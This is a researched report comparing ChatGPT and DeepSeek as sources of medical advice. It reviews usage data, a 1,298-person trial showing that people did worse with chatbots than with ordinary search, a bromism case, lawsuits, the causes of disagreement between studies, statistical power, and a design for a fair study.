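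Outside research also points to heavy use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. Its share rose to about one in eight around 5 and 6 am, when few doctors' offices are open. In a December 2025 survey of 8,000 American adults by the investment firm Rock Health, 32% had used a chatbot to find health information, up from 16% a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*, understates the increase, which was 16 percentage points, or a doubling.

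Many people also ask on someone else's behalf. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A carer may know less about the symptoms than the patient does.

There seems to be no comparable public figure for DeepSeek. Phoebe Zhang's *DeepSeek AI mania takes over China*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that more people in China were using it for diagnoses, but the opening of the story gives no count. The nearest Chinese figure is for AQ, a health app from the technology company Ant Group. It had 30 million monthly users in January 2026 and answered more than 10 million health questions a day (FutureCIO, 2026). Ant had spent hundreds of millions of yuan within a month on advertising its health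 assistant, so many of those users may have been new (Caixin Global, *China's Tech Giants Burn Cash to Try to Dominate AI Health Care*, 2026).

*Preparedness for generative AI adoption among Chinese cancer survivors* reports that 356 of 876 people surveyed (40.6%) had used generative AI. Of those, 54.5% had used it to look for health information, which is about 22% of the whole sample. The survey was online only, which probably raises the figure, and it did not separate DeepSeek from other chatbots.

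### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people at home with health problems ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that typically causes a sudden, severe headache. Each scenario also described the person's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

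For each scenario, participants chose which of five levels of care the person needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the right answer. Participants were also asked to name all the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Their list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list drawn up by four other doctors.

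The team recruited adults through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and balanced each group to resemble the British population. It assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

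The trial ran from August to October 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. GPT-4o was the only OpenAI model in it.

### The models did well alone, but people did not do well with them

To check that the models could handle the scenarios, the researchers also gave each model the full text and asked it the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
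| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group was significantly better than each chatbot group at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined. If about 33% of the chatbot users named one, that corresponds to roughly 46% of the control group. The control group also named more of the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

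The four groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care. Together they chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o's users rated the problems as slightly more urgent than the control group did (p = 0.023), but the difference was not significant after Bonferroni correction for three comparisons (cutoff 0.017).

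*The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes the models' result without participants as 95% diagnostic accuracy, which is too generous. A model needed to name only one condition from a list to be counted as correct, and on average the three models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have sought the wrong level of care.

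### Where the information got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often when it had to rely on what participants told it. The rate was at least another 31 points lower in the answers participants wrote down themselves.

The first loss was partly due to missing details. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. A sample of 30 gives only a rough idea of how common such omissions are, but they fit the gap between the models' results alone and in conversation.

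The models made mistakes as well. In two conversations, a model started with the right suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a participant in Britain a partial American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of the bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

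The second loss happened after a model had made a correct suggestion. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A person without medical training who reads that a headache could be a migraine, a tension headache or a bleed has little basis for choosing between them.

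The way people asked also limited the answers. Some asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no and leave out other possible causes. Two participants seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others used the chatbot well. One person held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

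Doctors had a similar difficulty in the NOHARM experiment, where they often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Improving the model's medical knowledge does not by itself solve either problem.

### Cheaper tests did not predict the result

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so the team checked whether two common substitutes would have revealed the same problem. The first was a set of 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, on the same conditions as the scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than their users had in the trial, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

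The second substitute was a simulated patient, with GPT-4o playing someone with no medical knowledge who asked one of the three models for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none. How well they named the conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real participants did.

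Nearly everything known about DeepSeek's medical ability comes from exam questions and expert-graded answers, so a high score is poor evidence that patients would make better decisions with it.

### Objections to the trial

Bean and colleagues used written scenarios instead of patients who were actually ill, to avoid putting anyone at risk. Somebody with a terrible headache may describe it better than a person reading about one, or may be too frightened to type a clear message. Participants were also paid £2.25 each, which may not have motivated them to try as hard as they would for their own health. However, the control group had the same scenarios and pay, so neither point easily explains why it did better at naming conditions.

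The scenarios covered common problems that people may recognise or can find quickly on a health website. A chatbot might help more with a rare disease, which is harder to look up without knowing its name, but the study can't show whether it would.

Some models in the trial failed to reply in time, so the team replaced 98 participants in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups. Another 101 people dropped out after starting the main task, but they were spread fairly evenly across the groups.

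The most important objection is that the models tested are old. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users had in July 2026, is better at asking for missing context and at recognising when someone needs urgent care. That should reduce the problem of missing information, since nine of the 30 participants added nothing to an incomplete first message. It is less clear whether it would also help people choose the right suggestion, because participants were given it and didn't choose it. R1's often fuller answers could make that choice easier by explaining each possibility, or harder by adding more of them. Repeating the trial with current ChatGPT and DeepSeek models would be more useful than testing them on another exam.

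### Families in intensive care preferred DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek has done well in a different kind of test, where lay people rated its answers but didn't have to act on them. For *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities*, researchers at a hospital in Dongguan, China, wrote 30 questions that relatives of intensive-care patients often ask. In October 2025 they put them to DeepSeek V3.1 and to one clinician. They removed signs of who had written each answer, shuffled the order and asked 600 relatives how satisfied they were with the answers.

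Of the 600 relatives, 400 (66.7%) gave DeepSeek's answers a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 260 (43.3%) for the clinician's. Two experienced intensive-care doctors and a group of actors trained to play relatives judged the other qualities. DeepSeek and the clinician both had a median safety score of 4.

The statistical evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. In the question-by-question comparison, the p-values for DeepSeek's advantages were 0.037 for completeness, 0.044 for the relatives' satisfaction and 0.047 for clarity and empathy. With five qualities tested, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.01, and none of these p-values meets it. A second analysis gives p-values below 0.001, but it adjusts only for differences in question difficulty, not for the habits of individual raters. The anaesthesia study probably had the same problem.

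The study also used a single clinician to represent the profession, and another might have written warmer or fuller answers. DeepSeek's answers were often longer, which the researchers accept may have raised its scores. They excluded questions that depended on an individual patient's data, and the relatives rated general explanations, not news about their own family member. Relatives who want to know whether a patient will survive the night need an answer from someone who has seen the patient.

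Relatives can judge whether an answer is clear and kind, but few can tell whether it is correct. The researchers recommend using DeepSeek to draft explanations for clinicians to check and adapt, and leaving questions about prognosis, consent and the end of life to clinicians.

Randomised trials of DeepSeek with patients are very scarce. Zhang and colleagues count 105 articles on its use in patient education, of which 91 were cross-sectional studies and only one was a randomised trial. They write that randomised trials of outcomes that matter to patients were "notably absent", so the one trial probably measured something like understanding or satisfaction, not whether patients were healthier afterwards.

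### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Doctors have documented at least one serious injury after someone consulted ChatGPT. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric treatment.

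The laboratory's method had measured bromide as chloride, so his blood seemed to contain far too much chloride, one of the two components of table salt. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Doctors used bromide as a sedative in the early twentieth century, when bromide poisoning, called bromism, may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions.

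The man later said that he had read about the harms of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered after three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks later.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what answer he got. They think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for that use, which was not what the man was asking about.

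A single case can show that such an injury is possible and how it might happen. It also gives other doctors a reason to ask about chatbots when they can't explain a patient's symptoms. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked something similar and came to no harm. It also doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the poisoning, since the man came up with the idea of cutting out chloride himself and might have found bromide through an ordinary search.

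Published cases are also a skewed sample of the harm, because journals tend to publish rare conditions such as bromism. Someone who waits two days too long to see a doctor about a chest infection because a chatbot reassured them would probably never appear in a journal, and their doctor might not learn that a chatbot was involved.

Two lawsuits make claims of this kind. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a California suit over advice on treating a man's mental health problems. Both claims are allegations rather than findings. Court proceedings could bring out the chat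 logs in these cases, a kind of evidence the bromide report lacked.

### What patients stand to gain and lose

The main benefit is access, because a chatbot is free or cheap, available at any hour and has no waiting list. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* says this matters most where care is scarce or where stigma stops people from seeking it, and gives the example of young people in China who turn to DeepSeek about their mental health. There is some evidence that a purpose-built tool can help. In a randomised trial, users of the therapy chatbot Therabot had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders than people on a waiting list. That result doesn't carry over to general chatbots, which responded poorly to users with suicidal thoughts when compared with licensed therapists.

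Clear language is another benefit, and DeepSeek has done well at it in some studies. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which R1 wrote the easiest-to-read material on spinal surgery, and another in which it explained knee ligament surgery more clearly than ChatGPT, though less comprehensively. But 42 of the papers in their review list poor readability as a weakness of DeepSeek, and 47 list incomplete answers.

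A chatbot can also help someone prepare for an appointment or understand what a doctor told them. This is probably the safest use, because a doctor is already involved and can correct mistakes. Using a second chatbot to confirm the first is less reliable, because both can make the same mistakes, as DeepSeek and ChatGPT did on bone tumours.

The most serious risk is false reassurance, which leads patients to delay care. According to the editorial, an independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, found that it understated the urgency in 52% of emergency scenarios. These included severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The advice became less urgent when the scenario included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. OpenAI has since changed the models behind the service, so the rate may now be lower.

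In the British trial, chatbot users did not underestimate urgency more than the control group did. The danger may therefore be less that chatbots make people complacent than that they fail to correct people's existing tendency to underestimate urgency. Still, a specific and confident answer could dissuade someone who was about to call a doctor.

The risks vary with the patient's language. The trial's participants all spoke English, the language in which the models are strongest. A person who writes in Zulu to an open-weight model may get a worse answer, and nobody has measured how much further error arises when that person acts on it. The editorial also cites simulated conversations in which chatbots recommended more tests and medicines to older and wealthier patients.

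### What users hear from the makers and health authorities

OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In July it opened the service to adults in the United States and added that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and that people should verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI's terms of use also tell users not to rely on the output as their only source.

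In the same July announcement, OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records so that ChatGPT can compare test results and weigh the options a doctor discussed. Many users will find it hard to tell this apart from diagnosis. Connected records may reduce the first loss in the trial, because the chatbot would already have information about a patient's blood thinner or earlier clot. But the records won't include a symptom that began this morning. OpenAI warns that they may also be incomplete or out of date, for instance by listing a drug the patient has stopped taking.

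DeepSeek seems to offer patients no equivalent guidance or dedicated health service. People who run a downloaded copy of its model, or use one through another company's app, may see no warning from DeepSeek.

There is also little official advice. The March 2026 editorial says the World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service are experimenting with their own AI tools. It calls for publicity campaigns and disclaimers to warn the public, which suggests that few existed at the time. Regulators usually treat purpose-built AI health tools as medical devices, but those rules don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

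The trial's transcripts suggest some practical advice. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom should give their age, illnesses and medicines, and say when and how suddenly the symptom started, even if some of this seems irrelevant. They should ask what could cause the symptom rather than whether it is stress, since a leading question could steer the chatbot away from the right answer. Someone with chest pain, trouble breathing or a sudden severe headache should call the local emergency number before asking a chatbot, and look the number up outside the chat. No study has yet tested whether people who follow such advice make better decisions.

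## Why the studies disagree about which chatbot is better

Zhang and colleagues counted 283 studies that compared DeepSeek with other language models, mostly ChatGPT. DeepSeek did better in 126 of them (44.5%) and worse in 73 (25.8%), and the other 84 (29.7%) had no clear winner. The studies disagree largely because they differ in the language and format of the questions and in the models they compare. Many are also so small that their results could be due to chance.

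A split of 126 to 73 is unlikely to be luck. If each study with a winner were a coin toss, a split that uneven would come up less than once in a thousand times. But the count gives a study with ten questions as much weight as one with a thousand. It also can't show whether DeepSeek is better or whether more teams chose questions that suit it. Some of DeepSeek's losses were also to chatbots other than ChatGPT. On one test of sorting emergency patients by urgency, DeepSeek's R1 got 48.4% right and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 73.8%.

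The evidence behind these counts is mostly weak. Zhang and colleagues rated 235 of the 353 articles in their review (66.6%) as low quality, 94 (26.6%) as moderate and 24 (6.8%) as high. Most of the low-rated articles used examination questions or past cases from a single hospital, so the ratings partly reflect how far the studies were from real patients. One high-rated study tested DeepSeek's V3 on 426 liver lesions. V3 classified them more accurately than junior radiologists and diagnosed liver cancer about as well as senior ones. This comparison with doctors is little help in choosing between DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

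### What pooling the studies shows

No meta-analysis from 2026 seems to compare DeepSeek with ChatGPT. The closest is *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 41 studies. It estimated accuracy at 95.4% for o1, 92.0% for DeepSeek's R1 and 89.4% for GPT-4o. After adjusting for the exam and its language, it found o1 and R1 about equal.

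The figures for o1 and R1 each rest on only two studies. Both of o1's results come from the US licensing examination in English, while R1's come from one examination in English and one in Chinese. On Chinese examinations that the analysis does not include, o1 scored 69% and o1 pro 75%. The ranking might have been different if o1 had also been tested in Chinese.

Kasagga and colleagues also found that the model, the examination and the language together explained 89% of the variation between studies. Some of that is probably due to chance, because the analysis fitted 16 models, ten examinations and nine languages to 120 results. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement has identifiable causes.

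### Twenty comparisons side by side

The table lists 20 of the comparisons. Where a study tested several models, the table shows the most closely matched pair from the two companies. "Neither" means that the difference was negligible or not statistically significant.

| Subject | Language | Models | Questions | Marked by | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate radiotherapy | Chinese, English | R1, GPT-4o | 33 | 5 specialists | DeepSeek in Chinese, neither in English |
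| Heart disease | Chinese, English | R1, GPT-4o | 25 | 3 cardiologists | DeepSeek |
| Consumer health | Chinese, English | R1, GPT-4.5 | 150 | Answer key | Neither |
| Radiotherapy exercise book | Chinese, English | V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 | 1,053 | Answer key | DeepSeek, by more in Chinese |
| Hives | Chinese | R1, GPT-4o | 12 | 29 dermatologists, 38 others | DeepSeek |
| Medical licensing | Chinese | R1, o1 pro | 600 | Answer key | DeepSeek |
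| Heart specialists' examination | Chinese | R1, o1 | 398 | Answer key | DeepSeek |
| Nasopharyngeal cancer | Chinese | V4 Pro, GPT-5.1 | 405 patients | A language model | OpenAI |
| Medical licensing | English | R1, o1 | 323 | Answer key | OpenAI, narrowly |
| Bone tumours | English | R1, GPT-4o | 249 | Answer key | DeepSeek |
| Pancreatic cancer | English | R1, o1 | 20 | 2 surgeons | Neither |
| PET/CT scans | English | R1, GPT-5.3 | 39 | 2 specialists | Neither |
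| Root canal, patients' questions | English | V3, GPT-5 | 37 | 2 dentists | DeepSeek |
| Misinformation | English | V3, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 2 experts per topic | Neither |
| Anaesthesia | English, Turkish | V3, GPT-4 or GPT-4o | 10 | 11 anaesthetists | OpenAI in English, neither in Turkish |
| Root canal, examination | English, Turkish | R1, "ChatGPT-4" | 130 | Answer key | Neither in English, DeepSeek narrowly in Turkish |
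| Children's dentistry | English, Turkish | R1, "ChatGPT-4.0" | 20 | Answer key | Neither |
| Dental specialty examination | Turkish | V3.2, GPT-5 | 1,027 | Answer key | Neither |
| Medical students' test | German | R1, o3-mini | 200 | Answer key | Neither |
| Diagnosis of written cases | English, French | R1, o3 | 180 | 2 general practitioners | OpenAI |

### The language of the questions

DeepSeek led in six of the eight tests in Chinese. Of the fourteen tests in English, DeepSeek led in four, OpenAI in three and neither in seven. These studies are not a random sample, but the pattern fits the results of tests that used the same questions in both languages, where DeepSeek's lead usually shrank or disappeared in English.

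The effect of language also depends on the subject. On the radiotherapy questions, Zhu and colleagues found that V4-Pro led GPT-4o in Chinese by 19 points on tumours and their treatment, but by 61 points on practical skills such as positioning the patient. In English the gaps were 9 and 18 points. The practical questions probably depend more on Chinese procedures and terms. Two teams that each tested a different one of these subjects would have reported very different leads.

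Language doesn't always matter, even on Chinese examinations. Zhu and colleagues cite a test in which Tang and colleagues asked licensing questions in both Chinese and English. R1 scored 91.0% and GPT-4o 82.8%, and language had no significant effect overall. Language also can't explain why studies in English disagree with one another.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

On questions in English, the studies disagree partly because many compared R1, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. R1 beat GPT-4o by 19 points on the bone tumour questions. Compared with o1, which also reasons first, R1 was level on pancreatic cancer and slightly behind on US licensing questions in Tordjman and colleagues' test.

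The pattern is the same for patients' questions about heart scans. In *Large Language Models for Patient Education in Cardiovascular Imaging*, DeepSeek and o1 had very similar scores, and GPT-4o got fewer perfect ones. GPT-4o was almost as accurate as the others but lost marks mainly because graders found its answers less engaging and reassuring. Two models that answer directly, V3 and ChatGPT-4.0, were also close in *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*. They averaged 6.22 and 6.01 out of 7, which was not a significant difference.

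But matched models do not always score the same. *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management*, which covers heart disease in people with HIV, found that R1 scored significantly higher than OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o4-mini. On basic knowledge, R1 averaged 3.86 for accuracy and o4-mini averaged 3.73. The review by Zhang and colleagues includes one test in ophthalmology where R1 beat o1 and another where it trailed o1 pro by 11 points. In the second test, a lighter version of R1 scored four points higher than R1.

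The mismatch explains very little on Chinese examinations, since V3 beat o1 by 24 points in Xue and colleagues' test and scored almost the same as R1 in Liao and colleagues' test.

### Free accounts, paid accounts and web search

In early 2025, anyone could use DeepSeek's best models for free, but ChatGPT's free plan could switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini partway through a long list of questions without researchers noticing.

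Answers from a smaller model could explain a few points of the difference. GPT-4o scored about four points higher than GPT-4o mini on questions about dental injuries, so if the smaller model answered half the questions in a test, ChatGPT's score would fall by about two points. That is much less than the ten points by which ChatGPT trailed on the Turkish root canal examination, though the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini may be wider in Turkish. On anaesthesia questions, the paid version of ChatGPT beat the free DeepSeek only slightly in English and not at all in Turkish.

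Giving only one chatbot web search can also skew a comparison. In a gastroenterology test that Zhang and colleagues describe, R1 got 77.1% of board examination questions right without search and 81.5% with it. The ChatGPT models had no search and scored 62.4% and 65.1%. R1 led by at least 12 points without search, and using its score with search would add about four points to that lead.

A web search may also find the answer itself if the question is already online. DeepSeek's R1 searches only when the user or the software around it turns search on, although Kasagga and colleagues describe it as a "retrieval-augmented" model, meaning one that looks up documents before it answers.

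### Images and the form of the answer

V3 and R1 work only with text, so questions with images can reverse the result. *Differential performance of large language models in advanced cardiac life support assessment* reports scores of 100% for GPT-4o and 70% for R1 on 50 questions about resuscitation. R1 failed all 12 questions with images but got 35 of the other 38 right. Without the image questions, GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 15 questions to three, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25 in a sign test).

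The same thing happened with US licensing questions. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, DeepSeek came last of five chatbots overall but got 86 of the 96 text questions right (89.6%), about as many as Microsoft's Copilot. The other 23 questions had images. If DeepSeek missed all of those, its total score would be 72%.

Hong and Huang (2026) tested DeepSeek and a later version of ChatGPT, ChatGPT-5, on a Chinese examination for senior ultrasound doctors. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek were close on text questions, at 92.5% and 90.0%, but on images ChatGPT-5 got 61.7% and DeepSeek 40.0%. The image score matters most to someone asking about a photograph of a rash, but is irrelevant to someone typing a question.

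In free-text tests, which chatbot does better can depend on which questions the researchers chose and who marked the answers. *Evaluating AI-generated patient education materials for endometrial cancer surgery* compares the two chatbots on a standard checklist for health information. ChatGPT scored higher on planning the operation (a median of 59.8 against 57.2), but only one of the three raters gave it a significantly higher score. DeepSeek scored higher on care afterwards (59.3 against 50.3).

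### Questions the models may have seen before

Some of DeepSeek's lead may come from questions that were in its models' training data. The radiotherapy exercise book is the most likely case, since V4-Pro got every question right in 13 of the book's 15 sections in Chinese but did much worse in English.

Researchers can test for memorisation by changing questions so that a remembered answer no longer helps. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* describes a test in which researchers replaced the right answers to 68 medical questions with "none of the other answers", so a model had to rule out every remaining option. DeepSeek got six wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26.

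DeepSeek's lead on that test therefore can't come just from recognising familiar answers. It could still come from comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one. Scimex does not specify the versions, and reasoning should help most with ruling out options one by one. Making the same change to the Chinese examinations would show how much of DeepSeek's lead there depends on memory.

### Why small question sets mislead

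Suppose one chatbot gives the right answer 90% of the time and another 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% cutoff, a study needs roughly this many questions for each chatbot:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% cutoff and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as power. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, or about 690.

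Few studies use nearly enough questions to reliably detect the difference between the two chatbots. Jiang and colleagues found that the median test set in 27 DeepSeek studies had 21 questions or cases, and the middle half of the studies used between 10 and 58. A study with 40 questions has only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference.

Small studies can also rank the worse chatbot higher. If both chatbots answer the same 20 questions and their errors are unrelated, the better one scores higher 59% of the time, they tie 17%, and the worse one scores higher 23%. Two teams that each ran such a test would both find the better chatbot ahead only about a third of the time. So we should expect some disagreement between published studies even if every team did careful work.

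In *Assessing the Accuracy and Readability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses*, the gap between the chatbots depended on how the answers were scored. On 25 questions about oesophageal cancer, DeepSeek gave 22 accurate answers (88%) and ChatGPT 18 (72%). Because the set had more questions on some clinical topics than others, the researchers also calculated a weighted score, which cut the gap from 16 points to less than five (88.9% against 84.4%). On 25 questions about stomach cancer, DeepSeek led by 21 to 15. Even this 24-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.11 if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples.

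*Accuracy of ChatGPT and DeepSeek in answering clinical questions* (2026) includes eight heart guideline questions. With so few questions, a sign test reaches significance only if the chatbots differ on at least six and the same one does better each time.

The figure of 690 applies if the chatbots' errors are unrelated. In practice the chatbots tend to fail on the same questions, so a paired comparison needs fewer questions. If exactly one chatbot is right on 10% of the questions, rather than the 22% expected from unrelated errors, about 310 questions are enough. That is still about 15 times the size of the median test set.

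### Old results in new papers

Research on chatbots takes months to publish, and some of the models are out of date by then. The study of heart guideline questions tested its models in August 2025 and came out in April 2026. Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 in Chinese in May 2026 and published in September. In November, another team published a comparison on Chinese hospital records that it had run in February and March 2025. The two papers came out the same autumn but covered DeepSeek models more than a year apart.

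Reviews add a further delay. Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, pooled 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7%. They searched for studies in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, and none of the 39 tested DeepSeek. By the time the review was published in May 2026, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had both scored about 83% on the Turkish dental specialty examination.

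Newer models do not always score higher, though. In *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education*, panels of doctors scored answers to 80 questions on high-altitude medicine. R1, the oldest of the three models, averaged 7.58, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro (7.35) and GPT-5.2 (6.91). A reader therefore can't correct an old result by assuming the newer model would have scored higher.

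### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Readers can explain these differences only if papers describe what they tested, and many do not. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 353 articles, of which 61 (17%) did not specify the DeepSeek version. Studies of chatbots in orthodontics are also inconsistent about versions and test dates, according to *Artificial intelligence in orthodontics*.

TRIPOD-LLM, one of two checklists from 2025 that address this, extends an older checklist for medical prediction models to language models in general. Which of its 19 main items apply depends on the type of study. Researchers who follow it should report the exact model and version, the dates covered by the data, the prompts, how they processed the output, who judged it, and how well the judges agreed.

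CHART, by Huo and colleagues, is narrower and covers only studies of chatbots that give health advice. It has 12 items. Besides the version and the prompts, teams should report when and how they asked the questions, whether they started a new chat for each one, how they defined a good answer and how they chose the number of questions.

A study can follow either checklist and still be weak. For example, a team might report honestly that it used ten questions, compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one and marked the answers itself. But readers would at least know why its results differed from those of other studies.

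### A study that would settle the matter for one language

If Turkish hospitals wanted to know whether DeepSeek or ChatGPT gives better answers in Turkish, a convincing study would start with about 700 new questions, written in Turkish by Turkish doctors and based on Turkish guidelines and what patients ask. The questions should stay off the web until the test is over, so that neither model can learn them in training or find them by searching.

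A fair study would compare the models that each company gives free users and, separately, each company's strongest reasoning model. It would use fixed versions and record the test dates. Web search would be off in the main test and on for both chatbots in a second test. The study would ask each model every question at least three times, in a new chat each time. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* recommends that future studies use frozen versions and repeated runs, and report how stable the answers are.

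To find out whether the language matters, the team would also ask every question in English, stating that the patient lives in Turkey. The effect of language is harder to measure than which chatbot is better, because it is the difference between the chatbots' gap in one language and their gap in the other, and both gaps are uncertain. Detecting a five-point change in the gap would take about 1,370 questions if all the errors were unrelated. With 700, the study could reliably detect a change of about seven points.

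Marking takes the most time. If two chatbots answer 700 questions once in each of two languages, every doctor on the panel has 2,800 answers to mark, which takes 140 hours at three minutes each. Giving 600 of the questions a fixed answer key and having doctors mark free-text answers only to the other 100 would cut this to about 20 hours per doctor. The doctors would need precise criteria, a practice round and a separate count of dangerous omissions. The smaller set could still show serious failures, but not small differences in quality.

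The team would publish its planned main comparison and statistical test before collecting any answers, so that it could not choose the most flattering result afterwards. Its finding about which chatbot is better would apply only to the versions tested. But because the questions and marking criteria would already be written, the team could repeat the examination part within days of a new release and post the scores online. It would keep some questions private so that later models could not learn them.
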